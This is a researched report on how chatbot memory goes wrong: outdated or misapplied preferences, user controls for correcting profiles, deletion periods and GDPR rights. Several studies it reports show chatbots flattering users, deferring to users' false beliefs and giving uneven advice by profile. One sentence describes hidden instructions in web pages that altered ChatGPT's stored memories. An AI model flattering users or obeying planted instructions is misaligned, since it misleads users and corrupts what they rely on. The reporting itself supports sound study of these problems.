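Here A is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and B is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight w is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated fact. If it includes all four, A is 1, B is 0 and w is ¼, so the score is 0.75.

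Six memory systems running on GPT-4o mini averaged 53.5 out of 100 on recommendations after a week and 39.8 after three months. Four plain models with reasoning on (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-32B) stayed at about 50. The longest histories didn't fit in these models' context windows, so their steady scores don't show that they kept track of everything. A plausible film suggestion can also earn marks without much knowledge of the person.

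The researchers then examined 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system and found that 16 came from outdated preferences it hadn't dropped. For instance, it recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Users in Memora generally mention such changes, so changes they don't mention would presumably be harder to handle.

An old preference can also influence an answer that is mostly right. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for material on Indian classical music theory. The chatbot recommends suitable resources but ties them to the user's former interest in texts and rhythms from the Pacific Islands.

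### Learning from rejected suggestions

People who don't announce a change of taste may still reveal it by turning down one suggestion after another. TEPA, a method from Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, counts such evidence. For each entry, it records the number of times later evidence has supported it (s) and contradicted it (f), and estimates how likely it is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

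TEPA removes an entry from ordinary searches once the entry has at least five observations and its q is below 0.3. An entry with one supporting observation and four contradictions has a q of 2/7, or 0.29, so TEPA removes it. But an entry with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions, which is far too slow for someone who has just become vegetarian. A second rule therefore uses only recent evidence. If there are at least three recent observations and no more than a third of them support the entry, TEPA removes it. It keeps removed entries in an archive and can restore them.

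In a test with simulated users whose preferences reversed, a memory that kept every old preference active led to the right choice 13.8% of the time during the reversal, compared with 83.7% with no memory. A version of TEPA that also tries out new entries before using them reached 87.2%. Over the whole test, however, it showed no statistically significant improvement over having no memory. Fixed programs made the choices in this test, so old preferences might affect a language model less, or in other ways.

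TEPA can compare two pieces of evidence only if it files them under the same heading. It would put the broken leg under health and the bike under commuting, so it would not detect the conflict until the user had rejected several cycling routes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that implicit conflicts are a harder problem.

### When to ask the user

For the user with the broken leg, the simplest solution is to ask, "Are you back on the bike yet?" *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes facts that an outside source can settle from those that only the user can. A chatbot can look up whether a restaurant is open, but it has to ask what "make it like last time" means if several earlier documents fit.

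One test gives a model a possible memory and a later situation. The model can store the information permanently, use it once, check a source or ask the user. Asking is the correct choice in only 12 of the 70 main items, so the results for those items are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked in 6 of the 12 when given short definitions of the four options, and in 8 when also given additional rules. Qwen3.5-9B asked in none with the definitions alone and in one with the rules added. Without the rules, it stored the information permanently in 7 of the 12, which could turn a misunderstanding into a lasting entry.

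Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the entry is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Let p be the probability that the entry is still true, H the harm from relying on it if it isn't, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is better than relying on the entry if

(1 − p) × H > c.

Suppose the probability p that an entry is still true is 0.9, and interrupting the user to check it does 1 unit of harm. If a poor restaurant suggestion does 3 units, the expected harm of relying on the entry is 0.3, so the chatbot should make the suggestion without asking. If the entry is "takes no other medicines" and the user asks about a painkiller, an error might do 1,000 units. The expected harm is then 100, so the chatbot should ask. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the difference is large enough that rough guesses will do. The entry's age and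 the kind of fact it records can give a rough value for p.

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the chatbot does next, so it makes sense to ask when an entry is about to affect a reply rather than at regular intervals. Checking each of 200 entries every three months would mean more than two questions a day. Chen and colleagues count redundant confirmation as a failure, along with assuming agreement that the user never gave.

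The chatbot can sometimes avoid the question by covering both possibilities: "The tram is easiest if your leg is still in plaster. Otherwise, the river path is open again." The user has to read one extra sentence. This may also be kinder than asking when the entry concerns a relationship or an illness, since "Are you still with Daniel?" is an unpleasant question to get from a chatbot after a breakup.

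### What silence leaves unknown

Every STALE scenario contains a clue to the change, but a real user might break her leg and never mention it. No update rule can make up for this missing information. Chao and colleagues point out that people talk to chatbots only at certain moments and about certain things, so even a perfect record of their conversations leaves out parts of their lives.

A system can at least acknowledge that an entry may be out of date. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants, treats an entry with no end date as "still true as far as known", never simply as current. A chatbot that follows this rule could say, "You were cycling to work when we last talked about it", which gives the user a chance to correct the entry without pressing them to do so.

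Silence can also be weak evidence of a change. Suppose a user used to mention cycling in one session out of ten, but hasn't mentioned it in the last 20. If she still cycles, the chance of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Suppose the chatbot was 90% sure that she still cycled, and assumed that she wouldn't mention cycling after giving it up. It should now be only about 52% sure, which is a good reason to ask her before planning a cycling route.

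The same calculation helps little with facts that people rarely mention. If a fact normally comes up in one session out of 200, then 20 sessions without a mention lower the chatbot's confidence only from 90% to 89%. Many important facts come up this rarely, including allergies, marriages and where someone's parents live. A user could be divorced for months before the chatbot could infer much from her not mentioning her marriage.

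## What a wrong profile does to answers and to people

If a divorced user's profile still lists her as "married to Daniel", the entry does no harm until the chatbot bases an answer on it, for example by suggesting a restaurant for her wedding anniversary. She will notice that mistake at once, but she may never notice if the entry causes the chatbot to leave something out of an answer.

| Entry | Actual situation | Possible answer | Will the user notice? |
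|---|---|---|---|
| "Married to Daniel" | Divorced in the spring | Ideas for the anniversary | Yes, and it may hurt |
| "New to running" | Has since run two half marathons | A beginner's training plan | Probably |
| "Wants short answers" | Said this about one email | A tax rule without its exceptions | Probably not |
| "Takes no other medicines" | Now takes a blood thinner | Ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding | Perhaps only after taking it |

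A true entry can also spoil an answer. If a user is a keen cyclist and a chatbot brings up cycling when he asks about his tax return, the profile is correct but the chatbot is using it badly, so correcting the profile won't help.

### Old preferences and instructions

*MemSyco-Bench* tests both problems with invented conversations. In some, the user's preference has changed and the chatbot should follow the new one. In others, the preference still holds but doesn't apply to the task, such as when a user who likes concise writing needs help with a team report that has detailed requirements. The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results as percentages.

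| Source of memory | Changed preference: correct | Changed preference: followed the old one | Limited preference: correct | Limited preference: applied too widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 77.7 | 16.3 | 79.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.3 | 22.0 | 79.0 | 19.3 |
| A-Mem | 73.4 | 23.8 | 83.0 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 56.9 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| LightMem | 51.4 | 48.6 | 33.3 | 19.7 |

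With LightMem, the model followed the outdated preference almost half the time, three times as often as with the full history. One reason may be that the model receives the old preference along with the new one. In a separate analysis of Mem0 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the model chose correctly in 53% of cases when the search returned only the new preference, and in 26% when it returned both. The two groups contained different questions, so other factors may have contributed.

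The scores for limited preferences may be low because Mem0 and LightMem failed to store or find the limits, which the user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. The researchers instead blame poor control over how memory influences the answer. But with Mem0, the model applied the preference too widely only 4 points more often than with the full history, and about half of its answers were wrong in some other way.

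Outdated advice has also bothered real users. In the two-week companion study by Quan and colleagues, one woman received suggestions she had already tried without success.

### Personal details where they don't belong

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, examined what they call over-personalisation. They turned 20 speakers from the LoCoMo conversations into chatbot users and wrote 1,700 test questions, which human reviewers checked. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, while others only appear to. Another group tests whether the chatbot keeps giving similar answers to different questions. The researchers scored this by subtracting the average similarity between pairs of answers from 1.

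The remaining questions test whether the chatbot accepts a false fact, takes the user's side in a moral dilemma or confirms a past event that never came up. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-4o mini, where higher is better.

| Test | No memory | Ordinary retrieval | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 99.9 | 77.6 | 42.7 |
| Question that only seems related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 36.6 |
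| Variety of answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.7 |
| False fact | 81.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| Moral dilemma | 83.4 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Invented past event | 68.5 | 26.8 | 23.4 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows mean little, since a chatbot without memory has no hobbies or family details to bring up. The comparison between the two kinds of memory is more useful. MemOS did worse than ordinary retrieval on unrelated questions, but it was also much better at its main job, answering 78% of the LoCoMo questions correctly compared with 49%. A system that remembers more gives the model more to misuse. (Mem0 answered only 6% of these questions in Hu and colleagues' tests and 67% in its developers' own, so its results here are doubtful.)

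Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant, and the models gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Filtering or compressing the retrieved entries helped somewhat, but often made the chatbot worse at using relevant details.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. It tested 18 models with profiles of 4 to 16 entries, all included in the prompt, as in the older Claude memory. In half of the models, details from one part of the user's life intruded into answers about another in at least 53% of the cases designed to test this. The worst intrusions were educational and formative experiences appearing in answers about health. On questions that called for a neutral answer, the median rate of deferring to the user's beliefs or identity was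 97%.

These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers used a search program that kept rewriting profiles and questions to find the combinations most likely to make models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. The tests can still show which models do better. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. Across the models, the two abilities were only weakly related, so a model may be able to ignore irrelevant entries without neglecting useful ones.

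Telling a model to use memory only where appropriate doesn't seem to be enough. In MemSyco-Bench, this instruction helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash resolve conflicts between memory and evidence when it had the full history, but lowered its score for useful personalisation by 13 to 21 points in every setting. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering the average score with the full history by about 27 points.

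*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models were 40% to 90% less accurate than humans at judging when a user's preference applies.

### Agreeing with the user

A profile can accurately record a user's false belief. For example, it might say that he learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, but that entry is not evidence that the claim is true. When MemSyco-Bench placed misleading memories like this before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

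*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) argues that such errors occur because signals about the user become entangled with factual knowledge inside the model and pull answers towards what the user would expect. The model may therefore get a question wrong even though it has learned the answer.

Most of these tests use invented profiles, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. A model then turned each student's conversations into a memory profile.

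The study measured excessive agreement using ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. Five models gave advice with no background, with a student's full conversations or with the student's profile. GPT-4o graded the answers and counted one as too agreeable only if it didn't hint at any fault. Its grades matched those of the majority of human graders 81.5% of the time.

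| Model | Too agreeable with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, but only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results support this. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also made some models more agreeable, by 9 points for Gemini. And in the two models the researchers checked, how well the model understood the student's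 personality made no significant difference. If the instruction does matter more, an inaccurate profile could make a chatbot just as agreeable as an accurate one.

Political bias depended more on how accurately the model had inferred a student's politics. The students rated how closely explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own views, without knowing which ones drew on their conversations. Access to the conversations made no overall difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had made no inference. This part of the study used full conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, so it doesn't show whether a profile would have the same effect.

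GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five models, and its results suggest that a profile does not necessarily make a chatbot more agreeable. The method for writing profiles was also simpler than the methods commercial products may use.

### The same situation, different profiles

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether a user's profile changes how a model interprets emotions. They wrote two versions of each of 30 invented people, one with money, education and good connections and one facing economic or social barriers. Fifteen models then took a standard psychological test about other people's feelings. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is that he will probably feel joy, whether the user is rich or poor.

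Nine people reviewed the questions, and the researchers removed any question whose answer might reasonably depend on someone's background. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
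| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Adding a profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Several strong models also did slightly better when the profile described an advantaged user. The general distraction of having a profile was much larger than this social bias. Only 33 questions remained in the test, so each one is worth about 3 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost three or four correct answers with a profile, but the difference between its advantaged and disadvantaged users was less than one question on average.

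Fang and colleagues rewrote a second test as requests for advice, such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?" Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women and non-binary people than to men. A version of Qwen3 4B did the opposite, so the direction of the bias varies between models.

These errors can occur even when every entry in the profile is true, and a user would have trouble detecting them because she sees only the answer based on her own profile. Some differences in advice are reasonable, though. A bonus at work may bring relief to someone in debt and mostly pride to someone who isn't, and a chatbot that ignored this would be less helpful. Although the test shows that models use background where it clearly doesn't matter, it doesn't show that they should ignore it everywhere.

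Training can reduce the problem. Fang and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on 500 examples in which the better answer treated the profile as irrelevant. Its accuracy with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. Before training, it scored 5.5 points higher for advantaged users than for disadvantaged ones, and afterward it scored 2.3 points higher for disadvantaged users. It also became somewhat worse at following instructions.

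### Five days of relationship advice

Except for the students' ratings and the companion study, these results are about what models write. They show that a profile can lead to outdated suggestions, irrelevant details, flattery and uneven advice, but not how often people act on such answers or what happens when they do. Two larger studies examined how people react to a chatbot that remembers them, but neither deliberately added errors to the memory.

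*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, randomly divided participants into three groups. Each person talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. For another, it received a summary of all earlier sessions, which a model rewrote each night. For the third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The results cover 992 people who finished the study.

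Participants noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to most of what they reported. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the five days and found it more competent and useful. Memory did not significantly increase the closeness that critics worry about or the usefulness that companies promise. The groups with and without memory also did not differ significantly in how competent or creepy they found the chatbot, or in how much they regretted sharing information.

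The number of personal disclosures per conversation grew faster in the memory group than in the group without memory, although people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. They may have been telling the chatbot more without noticing. Over all five days, the average was 3.3 disclosures with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

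The study also tested whether people rely too much on a chatbot by having it suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the other participants did. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, which seems harmless.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that appears to know people already may seem presumptuous to them. This can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that first day. That chatbot did have instructions on how to personalise its answers, which may have changed its style.

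After five days, people in the memory group were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had no memory were also less comfortable, which suggests that the conversations themselves caused the drop. The questionnaire group didn't show this drop for friends and experts.

Akbulut and colleagues mention similar results from a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues. In that trial, giving a chatbot access to earlier chats did not affect people's social or emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

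### Ten weeks of phone calls

CareCall is a voice chatbot that phones socially isolated people in South Korea once a week for a two- to three-minute conversation. Most of them are middle-aged or older, live alone and have low incomes. Public officials check the recordings and get in touch if someone is skipping meals or seems ill. NAVER added memory to the service in September 2022, using a system much like the one Bae and colleagues had developed at the company. After each call, a model updates short notes on health, meals, sleep, pets and places the person visits.

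*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 66 people who had the version of a chatbot with memory and 81 who had the earlier version. The researchers analysed 1,252 calls from the participants' first ten weeks. The table shows how often certain things came up.

| In the call, the user ... | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
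| Gave details about a health problem | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Gave details about medical care | 31.8% | 13.5% |
| Gave details about physical activity | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Expressed appreciation | 87.7% | 49.9% |

More detail about health could help officials notice when someone needs a visit. People also seemed to enjoy the calls more. One participant, whose toothache the chatbot remembered, said, "Even your family can't remember everything, can they?" A woman with heart trouble said in her first call that she didn't want to talk to a robot. The chatbot asked about her arrhythmia in the fourth call, and by the eighth she was thanking it for calling.

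The chatbot had also caused harm by forgetting. Without memory, it asked a woman with severe leg pain whether she exercised regularly, although she had told it about the pain. She answered that she couldn't even walk. Another woman thought she was listening to a recording and stayed silent for four weeks of calls.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the study wasn't randomised. The two groups lived in different districts and used CareCall at different times of year. The researchers also excluded 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never mentioned anything from an earlier call. Some of them had probably said little that it could remember, so the exclusion may have left a more talkative group. The two versions also asked different questions, because NAVER had trained the one with memory on extra conversations that prioritised health and meals. Meals came up in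 99% of its calls, compared with 67% for the earlier version.

Some people disliked the reminders. The chatbot repeatedly asked an 86-year-old woman with a worn spine about her back, and she kept replying that she was too old to get better. It asked another woman, who had lost teeth, how her teeth were. A man who wanted it to forget his illnesses asked, "What's the point of bringing that up?" In all three cases the memory was accurate. A system could avoid much of this by recording that a condition is permanent and asking what helps with it, instead of asking whether it has improved.

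Others found the questions too personal. One man took medicine for high blood pressure and didn't want the chatbot to remember which kind, so he usually said he was doing all right. If the system stores that answer, his profile will become less accurate because he doesn't trust the chatbot.

Jo and colleagues found only a couple of memory errors in the calls, such as "stomachache" for "toothache", apparently caused by speech recognition. None of the nine people they interviewed had noticed a factual mistake. The study therefore documents harm from accurate memories used tactlessly, but can't show how people react to false ones.

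### When people hold back

Memory can make people less open with a chatbot. *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior* (Yang, 2025) compared health chatbots with and without memory in an experiment with 84 people. Those whose chatbot had memory were less willing to share private information, mainly because they saw more risk in doing so.

The conflict with CareCall may be smaller than it looks. Jo and colleagues counted what people said over ten weeks to a service they had agreed to use, while Yang measured willingness to disclose. Someone may object in principle to a chatbot remembering things and still tell it about a bad knee when it asks kindly. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people tend to confide in chatbots as trust builds, which a short experiment would miss. It adds that few mental health studies follow people after a single session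 or a short trial, and that in those that did, earlier improvements have faded or disappeared.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examined real ChatGPT conversations, found that memory keeps a disproportionate share of diagnostic details when it condenses long chats. If a user mentions trouble concentrating during a stressful month, the chatbot may treat her as someone with a cognitive problem when she asks a year later whether to apply for a demanding job.

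## How users find and correct errors, and what the law requires

A user who keeps getting odd answers can check whether her profile is the cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people read and change at least part of what the chatbot remembers about them, but some show more than others.

### What each product shows

Claude lists its memories by topic. The user can open, edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. In Anthropic's example, a user replaces her company's old name in one short file, and every later conversation uses the new name. Claude saves information about sensitive subjects such as health only if the user turns on a setting for them. With that setting on, a notice appears each time Claude saves sensitive information.

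ChatGPT's newer memory has a prose summary. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can type a correction or highlight the wrong passage and correct it there. When an answer uses personal information, a list called Sources may appear below it, showing the chats, files or emails it used. Some accounts can switch back to the older list of separate saved memories.

Gemini gained a similar page in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an editable summary, sorted into categories such as work and relationships, and a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge could open it in a browser outside the country with a free account.

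| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main display | Prose summary | List of topics | Summary by category |
| If the user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it may remain | Entries made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |
| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| If the user switches memory off | Past chats remain | Pausing keeps the entries, resetting deletes them | Past chats remain until the user deletes them or they expire |

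The private modes differ in what they read. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting it. An incognito chat in Claude doesn't read the memory, though Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* notes that it can still read preferences written in the user's settings. Claude also lets users turn memory off for one ordinary chat. That chat stays in the history, and a search from another conversation can find it, so turning memory off is a poor choice for a subject the user never wants to see again.

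When a user switches memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the history, but Claude doesn't add conversations that took place while its memory was paused.

### Working through one correction

Suppose a ChatGPT user divorced in April 2026, and in September she finds "Lives with her husband, Daniel" in her memory summary. A thorough correction would go like this:

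1. She highlights the sentence and writes, "Daniel and I divorced in April 2026."
2. If her account has saved memories, she looks for related ones and deletes "Wedding anniversary is 14 October".
3. She decides whether to delete the old chats that mention Daniel.
4. She checks connected apps, such as a Gmail account with a hotel booking for the two of them.
5. She opens a new chat, asks for ideas for the weekend of 14 October, and looks at the answer and its sources.

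The first step may miss part of the problem, because the summary doesn't contain everything ChatGPT can use. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or taken from sources it doesn't list individually. If the anniversary is one of these, she won't have a sentence to highlight.

The old chats are a second risk because ChatGPT's background process draws on chat history. A later rewrite may use many conversations about a husband and only one correction. A good system would give the correction priority because it is more recent and deliberate, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether ChatGPT does this. Deleting the chats would remove the risk, but the user would also lose the recipes and travel plans in them.

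ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes it refer to a subject less often but leaves the original source in place. This is useful when a memory is accurate but painful, such as one about an illness that won't improve. If the memory is wrong, fewer mentions may make the faulty source harder to notice.

The final test can also mislead her. Sources may not include every factor behind an answer, and OpenAI warns that changes take time to spread through the system. So an answer on the first day, whether good or bad, doesn't prove whether the correction has worked throughout the system.

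Gemini has the same difficulty with connected apps. In guidance from before the memory summary existed, Google told users to delete every chat containing the unwanted information and also disconnect the app it came from, because if they did only one, Gemini could still find the information in the other place. After someone deletes an email, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

In Claude, the user would edit the topic about her family. But another topic, such as holidays, might also mention Daniel, and a search of past chats could return last year's conversation about an anniversary dinner.

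Deleting a fact from a chatbot's memory can leave a record of the deletion. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats she had, but it kept a record that she had changed something about cats. That record is harmless, but a similar one about a pregnancy could reveal the subject the user wanted to delete.

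Ellis also found that asking Gemini what it remembers gives inconsistent results and doesn't always reveal everything, so a user who gets a reassuring answer in the chat still has reason to check the settings page.

### How long deleted information remains

OpenAI gives several separate periods of 30 days.

| Action in ChatGPT | What happens to the information |
|---|---|
| Delete a chat | It disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days |
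| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it, but OpenAI may keep logs of it for up to 30 days |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats |
| Leave a temporary chat unsaved | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |

Each deletion starts its own retention period. If someone deletes a chat on 1 June but doesn't notice and delete the resulting memory until 20 June, the logs may last until 20 July.

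According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a deleted chat for longer than usual if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity, or if security or legal obligations require it. In 2025, a court in the lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats on a large scale that it would normally have deleted. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

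Deleting a chat may not remove its information from the newer summary. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reports that information the background process derived from a chat remains after the chat is deleted. OpenAI confirms this only for saved memories, which it stores separately. It does not say exactly how long information from a deleted chat stays in the summary, so it is safest to correct the summary as well as delete the chat.

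When a user deleted a conversation under Claude's older daily summary, its content was also removed from memory within 24 hours. Memory is now a list of topics, and entries stay until the user deletes them. Users can therefore clear out old chats without losing useful entries, but they can also be left with a doubtful entry and no transcript to check it against. It makes sense to check the chat first, then delete the entry, then the chat.

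Members of an organisation can't view or delete their Claude memory entries while memory is switched off for the whole organisation. In August 2026, switching it off deleted everyone's entries. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the entries are kept, and Claude can use them again if the owner switches memory back on.

Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and deletes ordinary ones after 18 months by default (Google, 2026). If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps a copy disconnected from the account for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

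### A list or a summary

A list of separate entries is easier to check. The user can judge "has a dog" by itself and delete it without affecting anything else. If the newest entries come first, she needs to read only those added since her last visit. But each entry stays the same until someone changes it. At five seconds per entry, rereading 200 of them takes about 17 minutes, and few people will do that regularly to find an outdated job title.

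Automatic updates can keep a summary more current, and 500 words take about two minutes to read. But a user who reads it in June and again in September could easily miss that a mild preference has turned into a strict rule, because each version looks reasonable by itself and the user would have to remember the earlier wording.

Some people also rely on the exact wording of their saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one user described saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", or standing instructions, and said the change had been very disruptive. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but an instruction such as "always give doses in milligrams" needs protection from a process that rewrites text. ChatGPT's custom instructions, which users write themselves, are a better place for it.

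The choice between a list and a summary matters less if the product keeps earlier versions. A summary that highlights what changed since the user's last visit would be almost as easy to check as a list. Gemini's history of changes partly does this. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans, though it is arguably less necessary there because separate entries are already easier to compare.

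### What a record of sources and changes would add

A more complete record would accompany each entry, or each sentence of a summary. If a user finds the entry "Is anxious about money" in her profile, its record might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| How it arose | Inferred by the model on 4 May 2026 |
| Original words | "I feel sick every time I open my banking app" |
| First version | "Was worried about money in May 2026" |
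| Later change | Shortened to "Is anxious about money" during a rewrite on 9 June |
| Confirmed by the user | No |

She can now see that the first version was reasonable and that the rewrite caused the error by removing the date.

The record would also let the system retire any conclusions based on the entry when she rejects it, as StateGraph does, and avoid making the same inference from the same message in the next rewrite.

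Showing the source of each entry can help users spot entries that didn't come from them. In 2025, the security company Tenable found that hidden instructions in a document or web page could make ChatGPT change its stored memories, according to Tech Times. Marking such an entry "from a web page" would at least give the user a reason to be suspicious.

Such a record reduces her privacy because it keeps a quotation and an old version of something she may want to forget. To stop an entry from returning, the system has to store some information about what to exclude, which is why Gemini still had a record that Ellis had edited something about cats. One solution is to delete the content of the excluded messages from the record and keep only their ID numbers. If she then deletes the messages too, the system can delete the numbers, since there is nothing left to exclude.

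### Whether people check

These controls only help if people use them, and there is little direct evidence on how often they do. Dash and colleagues studied donated ChatGPT histories, but their data can't show how many people found and fixed an error. The researchers counted requests to save a memory together with requests to forget one, and they looked only at messages, so they missed any edits people made in the settings.

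People may also stop correcting a chatbot if their corrections don't last. Some participants in Quan and colleagues' companion study found that their corrections didn't last or had given up making them, but they made these corrections in conversation, not on a page that listed the memories.

Checking messages before an entry is created would burden users less. Dash and colleagues trained models to predict what ChatGPT would store from a message and to suggest wording that reveals less. Over 94% of the reworded messages prevented the link to sensitive information while keeping a similar meaning. The predictions were less accurate, at about 60% similar to ChatGPT's real entries. Rewording can also remove details that the chatbot needs. For example, leaving kidney disease out of a question about painkillers makes the answer less safe.

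### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over these profiles even if a product has no convenient settings page. The United Kingdom has a very similar law. Four provisions matter most.

| Provision | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay |
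| Article 15, access | Tell people whether it holds data about them, give them a copy, and explain matters such as its purpose and how long it will keep it |
| Article 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data on request, and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement from the person |
| Article 17, erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases, such as when it is no longer needed or the person withdraws the consent on which its use was based |

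The company normally has a month to respond to a request. Article 5 applies even if nobody makes one, so a company can't wait for users to find its mistakes. It requires "every reasonable step" rather than perfect accuracy, and a company would have more reason to check a list of medicines than a favourite band. Under Article 18, a person who disputes an entry can ask the company to stop using it while the company checks whether it is correct.

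Nearly everything in a profile counts as personal data, because Article 4 covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Even "likes Nirvana" qualifies when it belongs to a named account. GPT-4o labelled only 28% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' study as personal data, but that figure is better read as the share with obviously identifying or personal content. The law sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, such as health or religion, and 54% of the study's participants had at least one such entry.

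People in the same study used their right of access to get copies of their data from OpenAI. The copies included their conversations, but the researchers had to find the memories by searching the technical records for signs that ChatGPT had saved something, which an ordinary user would struggle to do. Anthropic includes memory in its data exports, which is more practical.

According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google relies on users' consent for Memory in the EU and the UK. A user who withdraws consent therefore has a good argument for having Google erase what it kept on that basis. But Google also claims a legitimate interest in using past conversations to make answers more relevant, and the user may have to rely on the right to object to stop that use. Google also tells people that they may be able to have inaccurate data in Gemini's responses corrected. The right to correction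 also covers the stored profile entry, and correcting only one response would leave the entry that caused the error unchanged.

A profile is easier to correct than a model's weights. In 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it couldn't correct the error. The weights don't store that date in any one place. A profile entry is ordinary stored text, so a company would have trouble arguing that it can't correct a wrong birth year there.

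### An inferred entry such as "is anxious about money"

An entry in a user's profile is personal data even if the user never stated the information in it. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data about the candidate, so the definition includes opinions and assessments.

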